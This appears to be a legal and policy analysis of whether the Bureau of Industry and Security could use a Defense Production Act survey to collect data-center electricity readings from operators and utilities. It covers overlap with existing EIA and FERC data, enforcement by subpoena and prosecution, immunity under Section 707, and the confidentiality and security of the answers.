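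The 2023 order called for companies to report the location and total computing power of their clusters. Total computing power is a theoretical maximum, so it would be the same for a cluster that ran all year and one that sat in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection. Electricity data could show whether a site had enough power for the reported machines and roughly when they began to run. Utility data would also come from a different company, which would make a false report harder to sustain.

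Officials would still have to interpret a mismatch carefully. Vercellino and colleagues measured about 72.5 watts for an idle H100 and 696 watts under a heavy test. The chips in an idle 100,000-chip cluster would therefore draw only about 7 MW, so a low reading might mean that the company hadn't started using its machines, or that on-site turbines were powering them. A reading well above the expected level could mean undeclared chips, another tenant, or a less efficient cooling system. In either case, BIS would have good reason to question the company further, and would need the company's records to find the explanation.

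## Whether existing energy data rule out a defense survey

Under the no-adequate-data condition, BIS would have to find out whether another agency could supply a data center's electricity readings before asking a utility for them. EIA has surveyed utilities for decades, and on November 27, 2026, it proposed an annual survey of all but the smallest data centers.

### How BIS applies the condition

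The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts only data available to the agency itself under its survey regulation, 15 CFR 702.2. But the regulation is stricter than the statute in one respect, because it refers to an "authoritative source" rather than the U.S. Code's "responsible agency". A private body with reliable records is a source even if it isn't an agency, so BIS may have to check with grid operators as well as government departments.

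The regulation concerns the specific data that BIS requests, not the general subject. BIS could still survey utilities even though EIA already collects their annual sales. It could leave out questions about annual sales and ask for data EIA does not collect, such as hourly readings for named sites.

Courts have said little about the condition. In the burlap-bag case of 1952, the judge simply accepted an official's assurance that no other agency had the data. No court appears to have decided how detailed or accessible another agency's data must be, so BIS's own interpretation is the main guide. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept that interpretation, but it has a stronger claim to respect than most agency interpretations because Congress told the President to write regulations on this point.

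### What energy agencies already collect

EIA runs ten electric power surveys, which cover the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA 2025). On the annual Form 861, each utility reports its sales to broad classes of customer, such as homes and businesses. A data center's use is usually included in the commercial total and not listed separately. EIA also collects hourly demand every day, but for whole regions of the grid. Its power-plant surveys can include a data center's own generators, but they record the generators' output, not the site's electricity use.

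A new law will soon make Form 861 more useful. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Utilities will have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), which summarizes a fact sheet from one of the bill's sponsors. Each utility would report one total, which would reveal a single site's use only where the utility serves just one data center.

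The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, receives financial reports from utilities and hourly demand data for large areas. Some agreements filed with FERC name a data center. In 2024, for example, the grid operator PJM asked FERC to let an Amazon site beside a Pennsylvania nuclear plant take up to 480 MW instead of 300 MW. Such a limit doesn't show how much electricity a site actually uses, and FERC is unlikely to receive every such contract. In June 2026, FERC declined to take control of how large customers connect to the grid, which states have historically overseen, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge*.

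PJM, whose territory includes northern Virginia, will have a better list of sites. FERC recently approved a requirement that utilities enter customers of 50 MW or more in a large-load register, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Officials could learn the location and rough size of the big sites from a register, but not necessarily their hourly power use.

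The Department of Energy seems to want to track large projects over time, not just list them. In October it told FERC that being able to "continuously track" whether these projects open, shrink or fail would help assign the cost of new power plants to the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). This is modest evidence that the department does not think it can currently follow the projects closely enough.

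The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes grid reliability standards under FERC's supervision, has proposed standards for computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. It also investigates disturbances, such as the sudden loss of data-center load in Virginia in 2024, so it may have high-speed readings covering a few hours at some sites. If BIS wanted the same readings, BIS's regulation would probably require it to ask NERC first, even though NERC is not a government agency.

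### EIA's surveys of data centers

EIA has been working toward a data-center survey for several years and published a report on an earlier pilot in 2021. An agency must normally complete a months-long approval process under the Paperwork Reduction Act before collecting such data (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

In March 2026, EIA began three voluntary pilots, in Texas, Washington state, and the area around northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center in its region, so a company with ten sites could take part and report on only one.

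EIA's questions covered annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling and servers, according to an April letter from EIA (2026) to Senator Elizabeth Warren. To reduce the burden, EIA gave each site only some of the questions. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote that the answers would "not be official government statistics". He expected to finish a second round, in at least three more states, by September 30, and then to develop a mandatory national survey.

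EIA's November 27 proposal would create Form EIA-872, an annual survey of data centers designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and a total burden of 12,200 hours, or about 8.7 hours per response, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Comments are due by January 26, 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year.

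EIA's notice does not list the questions and, despite Abbey's earlier plan, does not state whether companies must answer. Both omissions matter for BIS. Voltgrid News also found no published results from the pilots.

| Data | Electricity use at a named data center? |
|---|---|
| Form 861 today | No, only each utility's sales by class of customer |
| Form 861 under the new law | Only if the utility serves a single data center |
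| EIA's hourly demand data | No, only regional totals |
| EIA's 2026 pilots | Yes, annual use at some sites that volunteered |
| Proposed Form EIA-872 | Yes, but EIA would publish only aggregate figures |
| FERC filings | Rarely, and usually a contract limit rather than actual use |
| PJM's large-load register | Site and size, but not clearly metered use |
| NERC's investigations | Possibly, for a few hours around a disturbance |

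### Whether the data are adequate and authoritative

BIS would have a strong argument today that existing data do not rule out a survey. EIA acknowledged in its November notice that no source comprehensively measures the energy data centers use, and a utility would find it hard to contradict the agency responsible for the statistics.

The best-known national figures come from a model by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers could use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. The model starts from expected shipments of computing equipment and calculates how much power that equipment would need. This is a reasonable way to forecast national demand, but BIS cannot use it to determine how much power a particular building used last August. The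 pilot data are responses about actual sites, but EIA itself does not treat them as official.

The argument will weaken if Form EIA-872 collects the data it is meant to collect. Opponents could then point out that Congress wrote "adequate", so existing data need not be ideal to rule out a survey. They could argue that the condition would never stop a survey if BIS could always ask for one more detail that EIA had left out. They could add that BIS should wait for EIA's results instead of sending 1,400 data centers a second questionnaire.

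The statute doesn't require BIS to wait for a proposed survey, because it concerns data that "are available" and a proposed survey has not produced any. The wait could also be long. EIA plans to collect 2026 data in 2027, so a data center that opens in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 survey. Because the industry is growing so fast, the government may most need data on the newest sites.

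Whether existing data are adequate should depend on the purpose BIS gives for its survey, because Section 705 requires officials to define that purpose before using the power. If the Department of Energy wants to know which regions will need more transformers over the next five years, annual use and maximum demand at each site might be enough. If it wants to decide which data centers to reconnect after an attack, it needs to know how much power each one draws at different hours. Even if EIA already had good annual data, BIS could justify asking for hourly readings in the second case, but it would have a harder time doing so in the first.

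The condition also affects utilities and data-center operators differently. EIA and FERC already collect so much from utilities that BIS would have to ask them only about individual large customers. The two agencies collect much less about what happens behind the utility's meter. No regular federal survey records how the tenants of a colocation building divide its power, so asking the landlord for each tenant's share would be unlikely to duplicate existing data.

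### Whether confidential data are available

Even if EIA eventually has exactly the figures BIS wants, it might not be allowed to share them. EIA plans to collect Form EIA-872 under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. If an agency promises to use answers only for statistics, that law bars it from letting anyone use them in identifiable form for another purpose, such as regulation or law enforcement, without the respondent's consent.

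Under the reading BIS adopted in its regulation, such answers would not rule out a survey, because BIS could not obtain them. The Paperwork Reduction Act supports this approach. It requires agencies to avoid unnecessarily duplicating information that is "reasonably accessible to the agency", and figures that EIA may not legally disclose are not accessible to BIS.

Opponents can reasonably reply that Congress wrote "available from" an agency and did not require that the office conducting the survey be able to see every individual answer. EIA's published totals are available to everyone. And if a promise of confidentiality made data "unavailable", other agencies could demand the same facts for purposes that EIA had ruled out, and companies might then become less candid with EIA.

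BIS has the stronger argument when it needs information about individual sites. The confidentiality law protects the answers a company gives to EIA, but does not make the underlying facts secret from the rest of the government. A company that reports its revenue to the Census Bureau in confidence must still report it to the tax authorities.

The result could be different for a study that needs only totals. Federal statistical agencies share a process for outsiders to apply to use confidential data, and EIA has proposed the security paperwork for successful applicants. If BIS only wanted to publish the total load of data centers in each state, it might be able to use this process or ask EIA to calculate the totals. In either case, BIS would have difficulty claiming that adequate data were unavailable.

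Confidentiality gives BIS the best reason to collect its own data when it wants to check on a named company, but that purpose is one of the harder ones to fit within the act. A general study of the grid fits much better, but EIA could do more of that work. The safest survey would have a defense purpose that requires identifying individual companies or sites, such as deciding which sites should get scarce transformers or have their power restored first.

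If the Department of Energy joined the survey, it would also have trouble claiming that data from many ordinary EIA forms were unavailable. EIA is part of the department, and it notifies companies on those forms that it must give their individual answers to other federal agencies for official use. Answers collected under the statistical confidentiality law would remain protected, even from other offices in the department.

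### Energy laws as an alternative

Some people who want better data on data centers would rather use energy law. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, argued in a letter that EIA can already require annual reports under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). That law covers major energy consumers as well as suppliers. EIA would not have to prove that a data center supports national defense, and its power would not expire with the Defense Production Act.

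This route still has procedural risks. In early 2024, EIA used an emergency procedure to require electricity data from cryptocurrency miners, then dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers after an industry group and a mining company sued.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to order EIA to create a mandatory reporting system with separate figures for different parts of a facility. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) argues that poor data force grid operators to plan cautiously and at greater expense. It also cites estimates of the energy behind one chatbot query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. That range is good evidence that researchers lack measurements, though a whole-site electricity meter would not measure the energy used by a single query.

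Several members of Congress have proposed reporting laws with environmental aims. The Clean Cloud Act, which Senator Sheldon Whitehouse introduced in April 2025, would have the Environmental Protection Agency and EIA collect data on the electricity use and emissions of data centers and cryptocurrency mines above 100 kW. The government would publish figures for each facility and charge fees based on emissions, according to congress.wiki's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*.

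Representative Steve Cohen introduced a House version, H.R. 6179, in November 2025. Under the bill, data centers and their utilities would report each site's location, electricity use, on-site generation and sources of purchased power, according to congress.wiki. The bill comes closest to a Section 705 survey of both utilities and operators.

Representatives Rob Menendez and Greg Casar introduced the Data Center Transparency Act in January 2026, along with a bill on electricity prices. Together, the two bills would make data centers report their water use, generate their own electricity and meet renewable-energy targets, according to *Democrats target data centers' energy, water use* (Portuondo, 2026). These requirements go far beyond what the government could order with a survey.

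| | Purpose | Who reports | What the government could do with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | National defense | Any person the survey's purpose justifies questioning | Administer the act or study the industrial base |
| Proposed Form EIA-872 | Energy statistics | Data centers of at least 1 MW | Publish aggregate statistics |
| New law on Form 861 | Energy statistics | Utilities | Track each utility's sales to data centers |
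| Clean Cloud Act and H.R. 6179 | Emissions and electricity costs | Data centers and mines above 100 kW, and their utilities | Publish facility data and charge fees |

If lawmakers don't pass the pending bills before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bills will expire and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Energy law is better for permanent, routine reporting. It fits the subject more naturally, and a law written for data centers could specify who must report and who may see the results. Section 705 has an advantage when the government soon needs an answer to a specific defense question that EIA has not asked. It also avoids the limits imposed by EIA's promise to use survey responses only for statistics.

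EIA could remove much of that advantage by requiring site-level readings under the 1974 law without making that promise. BIS could then request the readings for a defense study. Once BIS had them, the no-adequate-data condition would bar it from asking the same companies for the same figures.

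## How a survey would be enforced and who could see the answers

Suppose Congress renews the act and the Department of Energy asks BIS to find out which data centers should get scarce transformers first. On March 1, 2027, BIS sends letters to a colocation provider and to the investor-owned utility that supplies its building.

| | Colocation provider | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested for 2026 | Each tenant's hourly use and the output of on-site generators | Hourly deliveries to the building |
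| Who might object | The tenants | The colocation provider, as the utility's customer, and state regulators |
| Conflicting duty | Confidentiality clauses in tenants' contracts | State rules on customer data |

### From the first check to the deadline

Before sending either letter, BIS must complete its checks on the survey's scope, purpose and overlap with existing data. The questionnaire must also display a valid control number from the White House budget office. If it doesn't, the Paperwork Reduction Act forbids any penalty for failing to answer.

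BIS might not need a new number, because it has a general clearance for industrial base surveys and planned in its 2024 Federal Register proposal to use that clearance for AI reports too. A separate clearance for electricity data could take months, since renewing the general one in 2025 involved public comment periods of 60 and 30 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities*. The utility might argue that the general clearance doesn't cover meter readings, but that objection would be weak if the budget office had reviewed the actual questionnaire.

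Under Part 702, the survey regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), BIS sets the deadline in the survey letter. Its *Air Force Distribution Letter*, from an earlier survey, gave companies 30 calendar days. The same period here would make both answers due on March 31. BIS can grant extensions, usually of no more than two weeks, but asking for one doesn't suspend the deadline.

BIS can also excuse a company that has been in business for less than a year, has no connection with the subject, or would find the work too time-consuming. The exemption for new companies could matter because developers often create a separate company for each data center. But BIS doesn't have to grant it, and would have good reason to refuse if it needed data on the newest sites.

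If BIS asked the colocation provider for specific figures, the building's total use would be an inadequate answer under the 2015 rule in the Federal Register, and BIS could return it for correction. Surveys also usually require a company official to certify that the answers are correct. Knowingly giving the government false information is a separate federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, so lying would be riskier than refusing to answer.

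### Subpoena, court order and prosecution

If either company didn't answer, BIS could issue a subpoena, though there are doubts about whether the President has delegated that power for industry studies. The company could provide certified copies instead of its original records, or agree with the government on a written statement of what the records contain.

If the company ignored the subpoena, BIS would need the Justice Department's help, because the Attorney General controls all litigation under the act. Government lawyers would ask a federal district court to order the company to comply, and the judge would apply the usual test for administrative subpoenas. A company that disobeyed the order would be in contempt of court, and the judge could fine it for each day it refused to comply. Those fines would probably worry a large utility more than the act's own penalties.

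The government might be able to enforce a survey without a subpoena. Section 706 of the act lets it ask a court directly for an order enforcing compliance, which would be useful if a company disputed BIS's subpoena power.

A company could also sue before the government does, as cryptocurrency miners did over EIA's survey in 2024. But a court might tell it to wait and raise its objections when the government tries to enforce the survey.

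The Justice Department could also prosecute. The maximum penalty under Section 705 is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both (H.R. 7688 would raise the fine). General federal sentencing law probably already allows a higher fine, up to $200,000 for a company and $100,000 for an individual, because it overrides lower limits in older statutes unless those statutes expressly exempt the offense.

A prosecutor would have to prove that the failure to answer was willful, so missing the deadline by mistake wouldn't be a crime. A company that refused because it honestly believed, on its lawyers' advice, that the survey was unlawful might have a defense. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court explained that a willful crime generally requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The company would be safer stating its objections in writing and letting a judge decide them in the subpoena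 case.

BIS does not appear to have published how often it has issued subpoenas or sought prosecutions. Its 2015 rule traces mandatory surveys to the mid-1980s and describes the penalties, but gives no example of a penalty being imposed. There also seems to be no published court decision enforcing an industrial base survey.

Nearly every company may eventually answer, or BIS may not pursue the few that refuse. Either way, past surveys are a poor guide to how utilities would react, because many of the companies BIS usually questions sell to the military and want to stay on good terms with it. A utility worried about its largest customers would have more reason to fight a survey.

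### Duties to tenants and customers

A colocation contract may forbid the provider to reveal how much power a tenant uses. Under Part 702, a private confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse a company from answering, because the duty to answer comes from a statute. Many contracts also allow disclosures that the law requires, sometimes after notice to the other party. The provider should therefore make sure the letter describes the survey as mandatory, and notify its tenants before answering if their contracts require notice.

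Utilities must also follow state rules. California law, for example, generally prevents an electric utility from sharing a customer's smart-meter data without consent, but allows disclosures that federal law requires. In a state with no such exception, the utility would have to rely on the Constitution, under which valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

That doesn't excuse the utility from every state requirement. If a state rule only required the utility to notify the customer before disclosing data, the utility could give notice in early March and still answer BIS by March 31. BIS concluded in 2015 that Part 702 had no "federalism implications", and the regulation doesn't mention state privacy rules. Since a utility can't point to an express federal decision to override those rules, it would have to show that it couldn't obey both governments.

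The greater danger for a utility is answering a survey that a court later finds unlawful. An invalid federal demand wouldn't override the state rule, so the utility might already have broken that rule by answering.

### Whether Section 707 protects a company that answers

Section 707 of the act seems to address this problem. It protects people from "damages or penalties" for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the act, even if a court later declares the rule or order invalid. On its face, this protection covers both companies. Part 702 requires everyone who receives a survey to answer it, so answering is compliance with a regulation. A tenant suing for breach of confidentiality would be seeking damages, and a state regulator's fine would be a penalty.

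The protection depends partly on which department sends the survey. Section 706 mentions subpoenas separately from rules, regulations and orders, but Section 707 does not mention them. A company that answered a subpoena not backed by a regulation might therefore have weaker protection than one that answered a survey under Part 702. The Department of Energy could reduce this risk by relying on a regulation of its own. Its *General provisions* already allow it to issue subpoenas and demands for information to administer the act, and make willful violations a crime.

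The strongest contrary authority comes from litigation over Agent Orange, the herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam. The government had used the act to make chemical companies produce it. After the companies paid to settle veterans' lawsuits, two of them asked the government for reimbursement. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them six to two in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). The majority held that Section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity", but did not decide how far the immunity extends.

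In its brief, the Justice Department had urged the Court to read the immunity narrowly. It argued that Section 707 protects a company only from claims by customers whose orders it delayed or displaced to fill government orders. It also cited a 1995 appeals court decision that refused to let Hercules use Section 707 to avoid liability under environmental law. On this reading, a tenant or state regulator could still pursue a company that answered a survey.

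The narrow reading fits the text poorly. A 1942 law that preceded Section 707 covered only "default under any contract or order", and Congress left those words out of Section 707 in 1950. A 1952 Senate report, which the Justice Department quoted, said the protection covered liability "under contract or otherwise".

The reasoning in the Agent Orange case also helps companies that answer surveys. The lower court thought the immunity should match the risks created by the government's order. An order to produce a herbicide did not necessarily require the contamination that led to the lawsuits, but an order to report a tenant's electricity use requires the disclosure the tenant would sue over. A court following this reasoning would probably protect the colocation provider.

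A little-noticed 1975 law could cause more trouble for companies that answer a survey. Congress passed it mainly to revise the rules for voluntary agreements between companies, but it also provided that nothing in the Defense Production Act grants immunity for conduct "outside the scope and purpose" of the act or after the act expires. A tenant could argue that this removes the protection for answering a survey that was unlawful or was sent while the act had lapsed.

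The company would have a fairly good reply. Section 707 expressly covers compliance with invalid orders, and Congress later exempted it from the sunset clause. The law firm Haynes Boone therefore advised contractors during the 2025 lapse that the protection remained in force. But that advice concerned priority orders, so a company that received a survey after the act expired would be wise to ask for a court order before answering.

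Even if Section 707 applied, it wouldn't pay the company's legal costs or stop a tenant from moving to another building. It also might not cover information that the company volunteered. If BIS asked only for hourly electricity use and the company added a list of each tenant's computers, disclosing that list would be hard to describe as compliance.

### What Section 705(d) keeps confidential

Under Section 705(d), information is confidential if the government deems it so or if the company asks for confidential treatment. BIS deems all survey answers confidential, so a company doesn't have to identify which figures are trade secrets. A company might still request confidentiality in writing, in case BIS changed its policy.

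The President delegated decisions about releasing confidential answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who delegated them to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the head of BIS. The Under Secretary can publish or disclose the answers only after finding that withholding them is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Public curiosity about data centers' electricity use wouldn't meet that standard. However, neither the statute nor Part 702 requires BIS to warn a company before releasing its answers.

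Anyone who willfully breaks the confidentiality rule can receive the same penalty as a company that willfully refuses to answer. Another section of the act makes it a crime for officials to use confidential information to speculate on a commodity exchange. That could matter here because early knowledge of a large site's demand might help a trader predict local power prices.

BIS normally publishes survey results only as totals, and the letter in the Air Force survey also promised protection from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Totals can still reveal an individual operator's electricity use where there are few data centers. If BIS reported that two sites in a county used 300 MW between them, an operator whose site used 180 MW could work out that its rival's used 120 MW.

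Some state regulators use a "15/15" rule to keep published totals from revealing individual customers' electricity use. A utility can release a total only if it covers at least 15 customers and no customer accounts for more than 15% of the use. BIS could adopt a similar rule, but would have to combine data from large areas to meet it.

### Sharing within the government

It is less clear whether BIS may give a company's answers to another agency. Section 705(d) bars BIS from having them "published or disclosed", but it doesn't specify whether sharing them with other officials counts as disclosure.

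In 1953, as price controls ended, Congress enacted a more specific clause that prohibited disclosure of the price-control office's information "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress removed the clause in 1992.

A company could argue that Congress understood "disclosed" to include sharing with another agency. The government could reply that Congress mentioned other agencies only when it wanted to keep information from them. The government's argument seems better, especially because BIS conducts its surveys at other agencies' request. The Paperwork Reduction Act also lets agencies share what they collect unless another law forbids it. Officials who receive the information then face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as those who collected it.

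Past surveys suggest that some information could be shared with the Defense Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security Assessment* said the department would use the results of a survey of its suppliers in its budget and investment decisions. An earlier questionnaire, the bureau's *s2t2 survey*, promised the department an evaluation of each sector and tier of its supply chain. The military plans similar uses for the 3D-printing survey, including writing common standards for approving parts, according to Newsroom America. These descriptions don't establish that military officials could read individual companies' answers.

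In the hypothetical survey, the Department of Energy would need site-level answers to decide where transformers should go. BIS could probably share those answers lawfully, and could avoid most of the dispute by naming the department as a recipient in the letter.

### Using the answers for enforcement

BIS could compare the electricity readings with AI developers' answers to the 2024 survey without disclosing anything, because it would hold both sets of data. But a court might refuse to enforce a transformer study that BIS had really designed for this comparison. If an analyst happened to notice a discrepancy during a real transformer study, BIS would have a much better case for asking the developer to explain it.

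Section 705(d) doesn't limit the government to using companies' answers for statistics, so in this respect it protects companies less than the confidentiality law EIA plans to use for its own data-center survey. The Justice Department would need to see a company's answers to prosecute it for giving false ones. A corporation also can't withhold records on the ground that they might incriminate it, since the constitutional right against self-incrimination belongs only to individuals.

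A court's ruling would be harder to predict if BIS gave the readings to an agency enforcing an unrelated law, such as an environmental regulator looking for unpermitted generators. Courts often let agencies share evidence they obtained lawfully. But a company could argue that Section 705's purpose limit would mean little if other agencies could use the answers for any purpose. That argument would be strongest if the agency that received the readings had helped write the questions.

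The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could limit its own use of the answers, as it did in its drug-ingredient survey. For example, it could promise not to use the electricity readings to investigate AI training. Such a promise would probably make utilities more willing to cooperate, but it would prevent BIS from using the readings to check developers' reports.

### The risks of a central file

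Companies would have good reason to worry about a file listing the hourly load of every large data center. It would show which sites house the most computing, when a new cluster started running and how much spare power each site had. A rival could use this to estimate when a company could train its next model. A foreign military could use it to choose targets, particularly if the file also listed backup generators.

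BIS recognized a similar danger in 2024, when it called the information it wanted from AI developers "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. Its proposed rule would still have had companies email their first notices. A year earlier, hackers linked to China had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account.

In a survey about transformers, BIS could avoid some of these risks by asking only for the previous year's readings, which would reveal little about current training. It could collect them through an encrypted system and store site names and addresses separately from the loads. It could also limit access to named officials, log each use and delete the site-level data when the study ended. A larger, continuously updated file would need much stronger protection.

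Companies would want these safeguards in a regulation, because a later Under Secretary could abandon a promise made only in a letter. Changing a regulation under the act normally requires at least 30 days of public comment, so companies could object before BIS used their answers in a new way.
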